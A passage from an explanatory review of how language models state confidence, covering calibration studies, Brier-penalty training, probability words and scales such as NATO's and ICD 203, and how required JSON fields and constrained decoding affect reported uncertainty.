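Telling a model which confidence threshold to use is less dependable. GPT-4o was too cautious when told to abstain below a given confidence. When it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a stated threshold of only about 46%. Gemma 3 hardly abstained until the instruction was reworded.

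### What stated confidence tracks

Kumaran's later study tested whether a model's stated confidence measures its chance of being right. Four models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence without writing out their reasoning. In a separate step, each model was given its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The models had not been told about this choice when they gave their ratings.

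The models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers only weakly, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68. Token probabilities did better, at 0.62 to 0.80. GPT-4o was one of the four models, so its token probabilities scored at most 0.80 here, compared with 0.90 on the calibration questions in the earlier study. That weakens the earlier comparison between forced answers and free abstention. With an AUROC of 0.80, GPT-4o's 434 most confident forced answers could include up to about 136 errors rather than 80, which is no better than the 134 it made when it chose which questions to answer.

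Stated confidence was much better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer than whether the answer was correct. Across eight models, including four that reason in writing, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for standing by the answer than for correctness. Token probabilities showed no such gap.

The gap alone doesn't prove that stated confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. If a model estimated its chance of being right, with some error, and withheld every answer it rated below 60%, the estimate would predict the decision perfectly but correctness only roughly. To test for something more, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49, about chance). This supports the view that stated confidence partly expresses a readiness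 to commit. The test is less convincing for reasoning models, where token probabilities are a poor measure of the evidence for an answer.

Gemma 4's internal activity showed the same difference. A simple classifier using activity from right after the model answered, before any mention of abstaining, could predict whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. The same kind of classifier predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66.

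A "90%" beside a required field may mainly mean that the model would have given the same entry even if it could have left the field blank. Such scores help reviewers find entries the model would otherwise have left blank, but they are less useful for finding confident mistakes, because the model would have entered those anyway.

### Hedges, abstentions and ratings

How much doubt a model expresses also depends on the answer format it is given. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 short puzzles that left the answer open. In one, a pencil is in a red, a white or a blue box, and it isn't in the white one. If asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should say that it might be. Qwen3-4B wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it completed a sentence in words, in 27% when it could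 answer "I don't know", and in 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

The last figure probably exaggerates the problem. The prompt didn't require an answer before the rating, so a 5 could also indicate high confidence that the question had no definite answer.

The researchers then amplified 20 internal features associated with words like "might". This corrected 32 of 34 errors in the sentences and 30 of 82 in the abstention version, but only 1 of 241 in the ratings. In this model, at least, doubt strong enough to change a verb hardly affected the rating. The experiment tested one small model with written reasoning switched off, and larger models may behave differently.

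Written reasoning gives a model more room to express doubt, but that doubt isn't necessarily informative. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compares how decisive a model's reasoning sounds with estimates of its internal confidence. The paper calls expression *faithful* when the two match, whether or not the answer is right.

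Training a version of Llama 3.1 on long reasoning texts made it sound far more hesitant on graduate-level science questions. Its decisiveness, as rated by another language model, fell from 0.80 to 0.46. Yet its internal confidence rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89 by one estimate and from 0.74 to 0.79 by another. Phrases such as "wait, let me check" had become part of its style. A Qwen model changed similarly, although one of the two estimates of its internal confidence fell somewhat. Prompts that had helped ordinary models express their internal confidence more faithfully had almost no effect on reasoning models.

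These results depend on how one measures internal confidence. Across the reasoning models, decisive language correlated at 0.63 with an estimate based on token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with one based on agreement among samples. Someone who used only the first measure would conclude that the models' wording reflected their internal confidence reasonably well.

### What forcing does to calibration

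Suppose a claims system is allowed to leave a field blank. It fills in the field in 700 of 1,000 cases, gets 92% of them right, and marks every entry "90% confident", which is sound, if slightly cautious. The insurer then makes the field compulsory, and the system gets 40% of the remaining 300 cases right. It now has 644 + 120 = 764 correct entries, an accuracy of 76.4%.

| Cases | Accuracy | Error in the "90%" |
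|---|---|---|
| The 700 it would have answered anyway | 92% | 2 points too low |
| The 300 forced cases | 40% | 50 points too high |
| All 1,000 | 76.4% | 13.6 points too high |

The model has not changed, but its confidence figure is now badly wrong because it covers cases nobody had tested it on. Changing the label to "76%" would make it calibrated on average, but still too low for the 700 and far too high for the 300. Replacing a blanket 90% with a blanket 76.4% improves the Brier score (lower is better) only from 0.199 to 0.180, while marking the two groups 92% and 40% brings it down to 0.124.

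An average over all cases can hide the problem too, especially if forced cases are rare. If only 30 of 1,000 cases were forced, overall accuracy would still be about 90%, and the blanket figure would look well calibrated. The developer therefore has to measure calibration on the forced cases separately.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. They asked the models for a confidence figure, urged them to be truthful, and told them that a right answer would score one point, a wrong answer minus one, and "I don't know" 0.4. Under these rules, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 70%. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess anyway. The accuracy of these forced guesses can be calculated from the reported error rates.

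| Model | Answered freely | Accuracy on these | Accuracy of forced guesses | Calibration error, free answers | Calibration error, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 65% | about 20% | 0.147 | 0.104 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 68% | about 22% | 0.308 | 0.332 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 49% | about 9% | 0.497 | 0.446 |

Forcing GPT-5 mini to answer lowered its accuracy from 65% to 45% but improved its calibration. Most of its wrong guesses had a stated confidence between 10% and 40%, so its confidence fell along with its accuracy. Gemini's calibration got slightly worse. Removing the option to abstain doesn't have to ruin calibration, as long as confidence drops far enough on the cases the model would have skipped.

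These models had already declined to answer when they gave their guesses, and the request for a "best guess" may have led them to state low confidence. A model that fills in a compulsory field straight away gets no such cue and might state higher confidence. Developers can imitate the experiment by asking the model whether it would rather abstain before requesting the entry. Even if the form has no room for that first reply, developers can use it to identify the cases that need separate testing.

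### What training rewards

Part of the overconfidence comes from training, because right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that adding a few tests for false statements won't help while the main tests still reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam among the prominent tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

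A system that must answer has to guess when it doesn't know, so guessing is not the fault. The problem is that training gives the same reward whether an answer is marked "10%" or "99%", so it does not make the stated confidence more accurate.

Damani and colleagues changed the reward. Their model states an answer and a confidence *q*, and it earns one point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty:

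reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average penalty is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), as in the first section. Subtracting this from *p* gives

average reward = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The first term grows with *p*, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

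A model can avoid the penalty by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence, but it then receives a reward of zero, while an honest guess receives *p*², which is always at least as much. If the penalty instead used the logarithmic score, another common way to grade probabilities, an honest guess with a 30% chance of being right would receive about −0.31, which is less than the deliberate mistake would receive.

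This was tested on Qwen2.5-7B with questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. In two thirds of the cases, one or both of those paragraphs had been removed.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
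| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37. Its stated confidence didn't distinguish its errors from its correct answers at all, as one would expect from a model that states nearly 100% for every answer. The Brier penalty corrected most of this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. On mathematics problems, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

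The improvement carried over only partly to other tests. A calibration error of 0.21 is less than half what ordinary training produced, but still too large to take the numbers at face value. The model is also small and old by current standards.

Later work on penalties for wrong answers has had mixed results. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward of 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and zero for abstaining. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. In an early round with three models and two tests, models trained this way always scored higher than those trained with right-or-wrong rewards. However, the researchers graded both groups with penalties for errors, which favoured the first group, and only one of the six results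 was better than always abstaining.

In their main experiment, they tried several refinements on Qwen3-14B, such as varying *t* during training, and none helped reliably. They suggest this may be because the training method learns from differences in reward between several responses to the same question. If the model never abstains, a higher *t* lowers all the rewards equally, so the differences stay the same and the penalty provides no signal. A Brier penalty avoids this problem as long as the stated confidence varies, because identical answers with different confidence receive different rewards.

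Terven and colleagues got better results by training a separate checker, a copy of the model that learned to predict whether an answer was right from 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions. On new questions from the same source, the checker's AUROC was 0.852, compared with 0.779 for the original model's second pass. They used the checker to decide which answers to show, but a system that must show every answer could print the checker's estimate next to each one.

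### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Developers can also correct a model's confidence figures without changing the model. They test it on cases not used in training whose answers are known, compare its confidence with its accuracy, and fit a formula that converts the model's original figure into a corrected one. If answers marked "95%" are right 70% of the time, the system reports 70% for such answers instead.

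Terven and colleagues did this with the second-pass score *z* from Qwen3-14B, the lead of "True" over "False". They used 500 held-out trivia questions to find the constants *a* and *b* in

corrected confidence = 1/(1 + e^(−(*az* + *b*))).

On 2,000 new questions from the same collection, the Brier score fell from 0.314 to 0.189. Among answers with a corrected confidence above 65%, 23% were wrong, within the 35% allowed by that threshold.

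The same formula failed on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, where automatic grading marked 63.2% of the answers above the 65% threshold wrong. Some of these were probably acceptable, because the grading required an exact match with a reference answer. One of the researchers' annotators reviewed 62 responses from both tests that had been marked wrong and found that 40 were right. The sample wasn't random, so it can't be used to estimate how far the error rate would fall. The trained checker did better on NQ-Open, but 45.7% of its answers above the threshold were still marked wrong.

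The correction also couldn't make up for how poorly the original score separated right answers from wrong ones. Only two of the 2,000 trivia answers passed a confidence threshold of 85%, because the score didn't justify high confidence in more of them.

A correction can fail on forced cases in the same way as on a new set of questions. If the insurer fits its correction on the 700 cases that the claims system chose to answer, the formula will convert "90%" to 92% in the 300 forced cases too. The held-out cases should come from the compulsory version of the form, with the same model and prompt, and the developer should refit the correction when any of these changes.

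The checked claims also have to include enough forced cases. A random sample of 100 claims would contain about 30 of them, and an observed accuracy of 40% on 30 cases has a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points. Checking 100 forced cases reduces this to about 10 points, which is enough to show that a "90%" label is wrong but not to distinguish 40% accuracy from 45%.

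## Words or numbers

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind it, later described what happened next in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*. A few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65/35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the chairman had assumed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had worked on the estimate with him. They had all agreed to the wording, but their odds ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

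A follow-up estimate, *NIE 29/1*, said that Yugoslavia's Soviet-allied neighbours had become better able to attack at short notice, and that this gave "added emphasis" to the earlier conclusion. Readers could tell that the danger had grown, but not what the odds had been before or what they were now.

Kent wanted analysts to use a few words in the same way. Under his rules, as summarised in *On the Accuracy*, an analyst who calls something "possible" makes no judgement of its probability. Wark reports a CIA survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* that found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. Software that writes "possible flood damage" in a claims file creates the same difficulty, because a reader can't tell whether the chance is 5% or 50%.

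### Fixed scales

Many organisations have since tied each probability word to a range. NATO has a scale for intelligence reports, the US intelligence agencies have one in a directive called ICD 203, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has a third. They often give different words for the same probability:

| Probability | NATO | ICD 203 | IPCC (narrowest term that fits) |
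|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| 35% | Unlikely | Unlikely | About as likely as not |
| 55% | Even chance | Roughly even chance, or likely | About as likely as not |
| 62% | Likely | Likely | About as likely as not |
| 85% | Likely | Very likely | Likely |

In ICD 203, "roughly even chance" ends at 55% and "likely" begins there, so an analyst who estimates a probability of exactly 55% could use either term.

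The IPCC's terms also overlap. "Likely" covers 66% to 100%, so anything "very likely" is "likely" too. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, point out that this isn't intuitive, since a reader may assume that "likely" stops where "very likely" starts.

A scale can also clash with ordinary usage. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022), a review of research on such phrases, cites a health authority's recommendation to call any medical risk above 1% "high". Students and even doctors take "high risk" to mean about 40% to 50%. When there are more than two outcomes, "even chance" can mean an equal chance rather than a 50% chance, as in a raffle where 100 people hold one ticket each.

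### Likelihood and the quality of the evidence

The IPCC and ICD 203 both separate the likelihood of a claim from the strength of the evidence for it. IPCC authors can rate a finding from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", depending on the amount, quality and agreement of the evidence. US analysts also state confidence levels, but to avoid confusion, ICD 203 tells them not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. In both, "confidence" means the strength of the basis for a judgement, not the probability that the judgement is correct.

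The distinction matters most when someone could still gather more evidence. Suppose the insurance software gives a burst pipe a 55% chance in two claims. In the first, the plumber's report is missing, and it will move the figure to 95% or 15%, with equal chances. In the second, only a minor photograph is missing, and it will move the figure to 60% or 50%. With the costs used earlier, "flood" is the best entry for both claims today. The missing document could change the best entry only for the first claim.

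The phrase "possibly a burst pipe" could mean that the probability is low or that the file contains little evidence. A reader who misunderstands it may request a document that wouldn't change the conclusion, or fail to request one that would settle the question.

### What readers understand

A published scale does little good if readers don't consult it. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) describes a 2009 study in which David Budescu and colleagues gave participants sentences from IPCC reports. Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some saw only the words, some could look at the official table, and some saw the numbers beside each term. The last group's estimates agreed best with the official meanings.

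Wintle and colleagues summarise another of the group's surveys, in which average agreement was 40% when the numbers were in brackets and 27% when readers had a link to the table. Readers clicked the link one time in eight. Later surveys in 24 countries and 17 languages also favoured numbers beside the words.

Wintle and colleagues tested ICD 203 on 924 people, about half of them in Australia. Each participant read eight sentences from US intelligence reports and gave a lowest, best and highest probability for the term in each. The researchers measured how far these ranges overlapped with the official ones. For example, if someone answers 1–15% for "very unlikely", which officially means 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they span together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with the official range in brackets. A link to the table of official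 ranges, or a pop-up at the mouse pointer, helped far less.

These studies couldn't show whether the words next to the numbers had any effect, so Mandel and Irwin added a format with numbers only. Their 1,202 participants in the United States and Canada saw NATO's scale and then read an analyst's forecast that half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive, or that half would die. The forecast used a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), a word with its numeric range, or the range alone. The table shows the results for those who had seen the full scale.

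| Format of the forecast | Best estimate within NATO's range | Overlap with NATO's range | Best estimate of about 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 69% | 72% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 75% | 6% |

Adding words to the numbers made no significant difference, and it can do harm. Mandel and Irwin cite a study of cancer treatment in which people overestimated the risk of side effects far more when "up to 1 in 10" came with the word "common".

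The task somewhat favoured numbers, because participants had to answer with one. But the words did worse than imprecise translation into numbers would explain. The median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both at or very near 50%. Many participants seem to have used 50% to mean "I don't know", but numbers still had an advantage when those participants were excluded.

Almost a third of participants gave a best estimate outside the range even though they could see it. Some of this was probably carelessness, since about 19% of all participants gave a best estimate outside their own lowest and highest values. The experiment tested only wide ranges such as 60–90%, so it doesn't show how well a single figure such as 75% would have worked.

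An AI system should put the number in the sentence itself, because few of the people who read "likely" will also read a help page that explains what it means.

### What words can carry

People tend to prefer words when giving probabilities and numbers when receiving them. In one study that Mandel and Irwin cite, 99.9% of probabilistic forecasts in tweets by the US National Weather Service used words. Words are easier to produce, and forecasters may believe that the public can't handle numbers. They may also like that "likely" is harder to prove wrong than "70%".

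One good reason to use probability words is that they carry information that a number leaves out, as Teigen's review shows. People asked why a tennis player has "a chance" of winning mention her strengths, while people asked why her victory is "uncertain" mention her opponent's. Researchers call this property *directionality*. A phrase points either toward the event or toward its absence, whatever the probability.

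The choice of phrase can also reflect whether the chance of an outcome has risen or fallen. People tend to call an outcome "probable" if its chance has risen from 30% to 60%, and "not certain" if it has fallen from 90% to 60%. Other phrases show where the doubt comes from. "There is a good chance of another flood" suggests randomness in the world, while "I'm fairly sure it was a flood" suggests limits to the speaker's knowledge.

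A short explanation, such as "60%, down from 90% because the plumber found no leak", can give the number, the direction of change and the reason. This is more dependable than relying on the reader to notice the difference between "probable" and "not certain".

Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, raise a deeper objection to numbers. They accept that a 70 percent probability of bacterial infection can be useful to a doctor, but they contrast this with a patient who visits often with vague, changing complaints that might point to domestic abuse. The doctor has to decide how to interpret the symptoms, what to write in the record, and whether asking directly could put the patient at risk. Similarly, a teacher may wonder whether a student's reading of a religious theme reflects cultural bias or weak analysis. They argue that in such cases several interpretations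 can be legitimate, and no missing fact would settle which is right. They call this *hermeneutic* uncertainty.

The objection is sound where there is no outcome to check. If nothing could ever show that the student's reading was biased, a system can't be right about it 70% of the time, and calibration has no meaning. But the cases also contain ordinary questions of fact. The question of whether someone is hurting the patient has a true answer, even if the doctor never learns it, and the doctor must decide whether to write something in the record. A system can give a probability for the factual part and describe the contested part in words.

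Delacroix and colleagues propose that professional communities work out together how AI systems should express this kind of doubt. They suggest, for example, a marker on feedback to students that distinguishes contested interpretations from technical writing errors. They argue for this approach but do not test it, so it is not yet known whether such markers would improve anyone's decisions.

### Implied advice

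Directionality can turn a statement of probability into advice. In an experiment that Teigen describes, participants read about Marianne, who was considering a new and controversial treatment for migraine. When told there was "some possibility" it would help, nearly all advised her to try it. When told it was "quite uncertain" it would help, only a third did, although people take both phrases to mean a chance of about 30% to 35%. Of the participants given a number instead, 58% recommended the treatment.

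Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested how using words or numbers affects an adviser's credibility. In two experiments, with 258 and 601 participants, a financial adviser said either that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially or that it had about a 20% chance (25% in the second experiment) of doing so. Participants found the adviser who gave a number more credible if the stock then rose, and the one who said "unlikely" more credible if it fell. Credibility did not differ between "likely" and the matching high numbers.

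The explanation is that "unlikely" sounded like "don't buy". Participants in the second experiment rated forecasts in words as conveying a recommendation more clearly than forecasts in numbers, but a probability less clearly. Credibility depended mostly on whether the implied advice had turned out well. Once the researchers accounted for that, the accuracy of the stated probability had almost no effect.

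A well-calibrated system that calls 25% chances "unlikely" will seem to have given bad advice in a quarter of those cases, which makes it harder for users to learn how far to trust the system.

The insurance example shows that an accurate word can mislead a reader. The software gives a flood a 35% chance, which is "unlikely" on NATO's scale. A clerk who reads "flood unlikely" probably won't record a flood, even though that entry has the lowest expected loss. Collins and Mandel recommend numbers for forecasts and reasoned arguments for advice. This fits the earlier suggestion to use one field for the most likely cause and another for how to handle the claim.

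### Room for persuasion

Vague words also help people who want to mislead without lying. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) paired 500 senders with 500 receivers. Each sender knew the chance of drawing a red ball from a box, wrote a number, picked one of 13 phrases, and chose whether to send the number or the phrase. Some senders earned more when the receiver guessed accurately, others when the guess was high, and others when it was low.

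Senders who wanted the receiver to be accurate chose words rather than numbers 14% of the time. An incentive to push the receiver's guess up or down raised that share by 25 percentage points. In a second experiment, academic researchers reported a study's findings to policymakers, and an incentive to make the effect look large raised the use of words by 29 percentage points.

Thaler and colleagues attribute this to deniability. If the true chance is 57%, saying "66%" is a lie, but saying "probable" is defensible and may persuade just as well. Most senders kept their numbers close to the truth even when they stood to gain from exaggeration. Those who preferred words slanted their words more than their numbers. The slanting swayed receivers, who guessed 23 points higher when the sender wanted a high guess than when the sender wanted a low one. Receivers who knew about the incentive didn't correct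 for it enough.

The senders were people, so the study doesn't show that language models choose words strategically. But a company that sells claims software has a similar incentive when it decides whether to display "high confidence" or "71%".

### Ranges and false precision

A range such as "50–60%" is more precise than a vague word, but senders can still use it to persuade. Thaler and colleagues also let other senders choose between a number and a range ten percentage points wide. An incentive to persuade increased the use of ranges by 30 points, about as much as it had increased the use of words. A sender who knows that the chance is 57% can truthfully send "between 55 and 65 percent" and hope that the receiver guesses high.

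Readers also interpret ranges inconsistently. According to Teigen, people find narrow ranges more informative, and less numerate readers wrongly believe that a narrower range is more likely to contain the answer. Many readers treat all values inside a range as equally likely and count anything just outside as an error. People who give ranges make mistakes too. Software developers estimating how long tasks would take gave equally wide ranges whether they were supposed to be 50%, 75% or 90% sure.

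The opposite fault is giving a number that is more precise than the evidence supports. "55.3%" implies that the system can distinguish 55.3% from 55.4%. But checking 100 outputs leaves a margin of error of about 10 points, as in the earlier example, and reducing it to one point would require checking about 9,500.

Rounding 55% to 60% adds only 0.0025 to the average Brier penalty. If the system writes "likely" instead and the reader takes this to mean 75%, the extra penalty is 0.04, sixteen times as much. Concern about false precision therefore justifies writing "about 55%" but not replacing the number with a word.

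A range is more useful when it reports something that the single figure can't. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), written for the European Food Safety Authority, distinguishes eight ways of expressing uncertainty, including a precise probability, an approximate one, and a description of where the uncertainty comes from. In the claim with the missing plumber's report, the clerk can see how much depends on the report if the software writes "55%, but the report could move this to 15% or 95%". Writing only "15–95%" would suggest that the software has almost no information.

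### Language models and probability words

Language models learn probability words from human writing. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what percentage each of 11 expressions stood for and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did but generally gave higher figures, except for fixed points such as "impossible" and "even chance". The biggest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%.

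A reader who follows the human averages will therefore infer a somewhat lower probability than the model means. If a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", the patient may be too reassured. But the human figures are old, and readers vary. Participants in Collins and Mandel's second experiment put "unlikely" at 48% on average, far above the 30% or less that Teigen gives as its usual meaning. Readers like them would infer a higher probability than the model means.

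Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models use words for probabilities consistently. They gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word meant. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and about 27 for GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3 8B. Answering 50 every time would have given an average error of 25. If one small model passes "likely" to another, the original probability may be lost entirely.

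Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and others, which found that models also assign a higher number to the same phrase when they believe the statement it qualifies. A model that reads "probably a flood" in another system's report may therefore mix its own estimate of the chance of a flood into its reading of the phrase.

#### Choosing the word

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested how well nine language models, most of them small, put forecasts into words. Each forecast was a list of 100 probabilities, like those a statistical model might produce for a flood or a cancer diagnosis. The language model had to choose one of seven terms for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. Its score, from 0 to 1, depended on whether it used stronger terms for higher values and whether it used all the terms.

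GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood and always chose the same term for the same input. On certainty it scored 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain". Giving them the relevant statistics directly didn't help, so arithmetic wasn't the cause of the low scores.

The low scores on certainty are partly a result of the test. At a 55% chance, even the least certain forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 7 points, and the prompt didn't specify how much spread counted as "highly uncertain". When the researchers scored the models against the spread, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Still, developers can't rely on a model to report the quality of the evidence in words that nobody has defined. Once a developer has defined them, software can look up the right term without a language model.

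#### From hedges to numbers

A developer may want a number when a model expresses its confidence only through hedges in its text. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected 10,000 hedged answers from four language models and had five people rate each from 0 to 100. They then trained a small program to predict the ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when they asked it directly.

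That accuracy is partly due to how the researchers selected the test data. They discarded about three quarters of the 50,000 ratings, mostly because those ratings were far from the average for a given level of confidence. The program therefore predicts how a typical reader interprets a hedge, but doesn't show how much readers disagree.

Tao and colleagues also compared hedges with stated numbers from the same models. These are the results for GPT-5-mini, which the researchers had told to hedge when unsure:

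| Test | Calibration error: hedges | Calibration error: numbers | AUROC: hedges | AUROC: numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| NQ-Open | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| PopQA | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

On two of the three tests, the hedges were better calibrated, but the numbers were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Numbers are the better starting point for a developer who can correct them afterwards, because correction can fix poor calibration but not poor separation. The choice is less clear for a reader who sees the model's output uncorrected.

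#### Training hedges to match confidence

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to hedge in line with how consistently they answer. They sampled ten answers to each question, measured how often the others agreed with each one, added a hedge from a fixed table, and trained the model on the result. They scored how well the hedges matched the model's consistency, where 0.5 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. OLMo 2 13B, an open model, rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA. Asking it to express uncertainty raised the score only to 0.58. A version that expressed uncertainty in numbers reached 0.81.

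The training didn't make the answers more accurate, and wasn't meant to. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times will learn to label that answer "certain".

The table also assigns different words to nearly equal confidences, so 55% becomes "possible" and 56% becomes "likely". At the lower end, the hedges make answers read as denials. Asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley had. This makes little sense as a forced answer, because the reader wanted the model's best guess and was told who probably didn't direct the film. More than half of the trained model's answers on PopQA contained "impossible" or "almost impossible". "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but the chance is only about 25%" would express the same confidence without seeming to reject the answer.

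#### Other languages

A hedge may convey a different level of confidence when it is translated. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages how confident an AI system seemed in 80 hedged answers per language, which covered the same four levels of confidence. On average, Italian speakers' ratings ranged from 47% to 69% and Japanese speakers' from 34% to 60%. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the weakest hedges higher than most others did, and Japanese speakers rated the strongest ones lower.

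Only seven to ten people rated each language, and GPT-5 mini wrote the hedges, so some of the differences may come from its phrasing. But a company that translates its claims software can't assume that the Japanese word for "likely" will convey the same chance as the English one, a problem that percentages avoid.

Terranova and colleagues also compared 23 open models on multiple-choice questions. Stated numbers were the worst calibrated of the methods tested, and hedges were somewhat better. All methods were better calibrated in English than in most of the other languages. A percentage may be easier to translate than a hedge, but it still needs testing in each language.

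### One judgement in four formats

The insurance software gives a burst pipe a 55% chance, a flood 35% and a roof leak 10%. It could report the first figure in any of these ways:

| Format | Text | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | "Likely a burst pipe." | Which cause is ahead | Whether the chance is 55% or 80%; any sign that a flood is a serious alternative |
| Word and range | "Even chance (40–60%) of a burst pipe." | The rough probability | That the pipe is the most probable cause; "even chance" also suggests two causes, not three |
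| Number | "Burst pipe, 55%." | A figure that others can check and use in calculations | The other causes, the reasons and the quality of the evidence |
| Number and reason | "Burst pipe about 55%, flood about 35%. Photographs only; plumber's report missing." | The probabilities, the main alternative and what would settle the question | Brevity; it may not fit in the field |

How much these losses matter depends on the decision. With the costs from the earlier example and a roof leak at 10%, "flood" is the best entry as long as the chance of a burst pipe is below 75%. All of "40–60%" is below 75%, so a clerk who knows the costs could choose correctly from the range, even though it is less exact than 55%. "Likely" covers 55% to 80% in ICD 203 and 60% to 90% in NATO's scale. Both ranges extend above and below 75%, so the clerk can't tell which entry is better, and the word suggests the pipe.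 Only the last format also identifies the document to ask for before making the entry.

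## Forms and fixed formats

A form may have no room for an answer like "about 55%, photographs only". If the claims software must choose one of three entries, it has to record any doubt in another field or leave it out. Many language models now fill in such forms because other programs read the output and require the same fields in the same places every time.

### How a form constrains a model

Developers usually request this kind of output in JSON, a text format of named fields and values. A *schema* lists the fields, marks which are required and sets what each may contain, such as free text, a number or one value from a fixed list.

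A developer can put the schema in the prompt and hope that the model follows it, or enforce it through *constrained decoding*. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Before the model writes each token, a separate program checks which tokens in the vocabulary could still lead to a valid form and sets the probability of all the others to zero. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and uses them to pick the next token.

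Suppose the claims model would most likely write "unclear", but the schema allows only three causes. If each entry is a single token, the software divides the three remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.40:

| Entry | Without the schema | With the schema |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear | 60% | 0% |
| Burst pipe | 22% | 55% |
| Flood | 14% | 35% |
| Roof leak | 4% | 10% |

The 55% may still be a fair estimate of the probability that a pipe burst, because the 60% was a tendency to write "unclear", not the probability of a fourth cause. But a reader would have taken that tendency as a warning, and the finished form doesn't show it. A developer who wants to report it has to read the probabilities before the software rescales them.

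*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that the method generally improves answers because it removes invalid outputs and shifts probability toward valid ones. This works when the list of valid outputs includes the right answer. If the evidence supports only "unclear" and the list omits it, the same shift guarantees an unsupported answer.

The companies that sell access to models set some of these rules. OpenAI's guide *Structured Outputs* tells developers to mark every field as required. A field can still accept *null*, the empty value, but only if the developer adds that option. The guide also warns that the model will always try to follow the schema, so it may invent content when the input is unrelated to it.

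Anthropic's *Structured outputs* allows up to 24 optional fields per request and up to 16 that combine types, such as "text or null". If a schema is too complex, it suggests making a field required and having the model enter a reasonable default. That is harmless for a temperature unit, but if the field records the cause of damage, a reader couldn't tell the default from a finding. Adding "insufficient evidence" to a closed list of text values doesn't count toward the limit of 16, because the field still has only one type.

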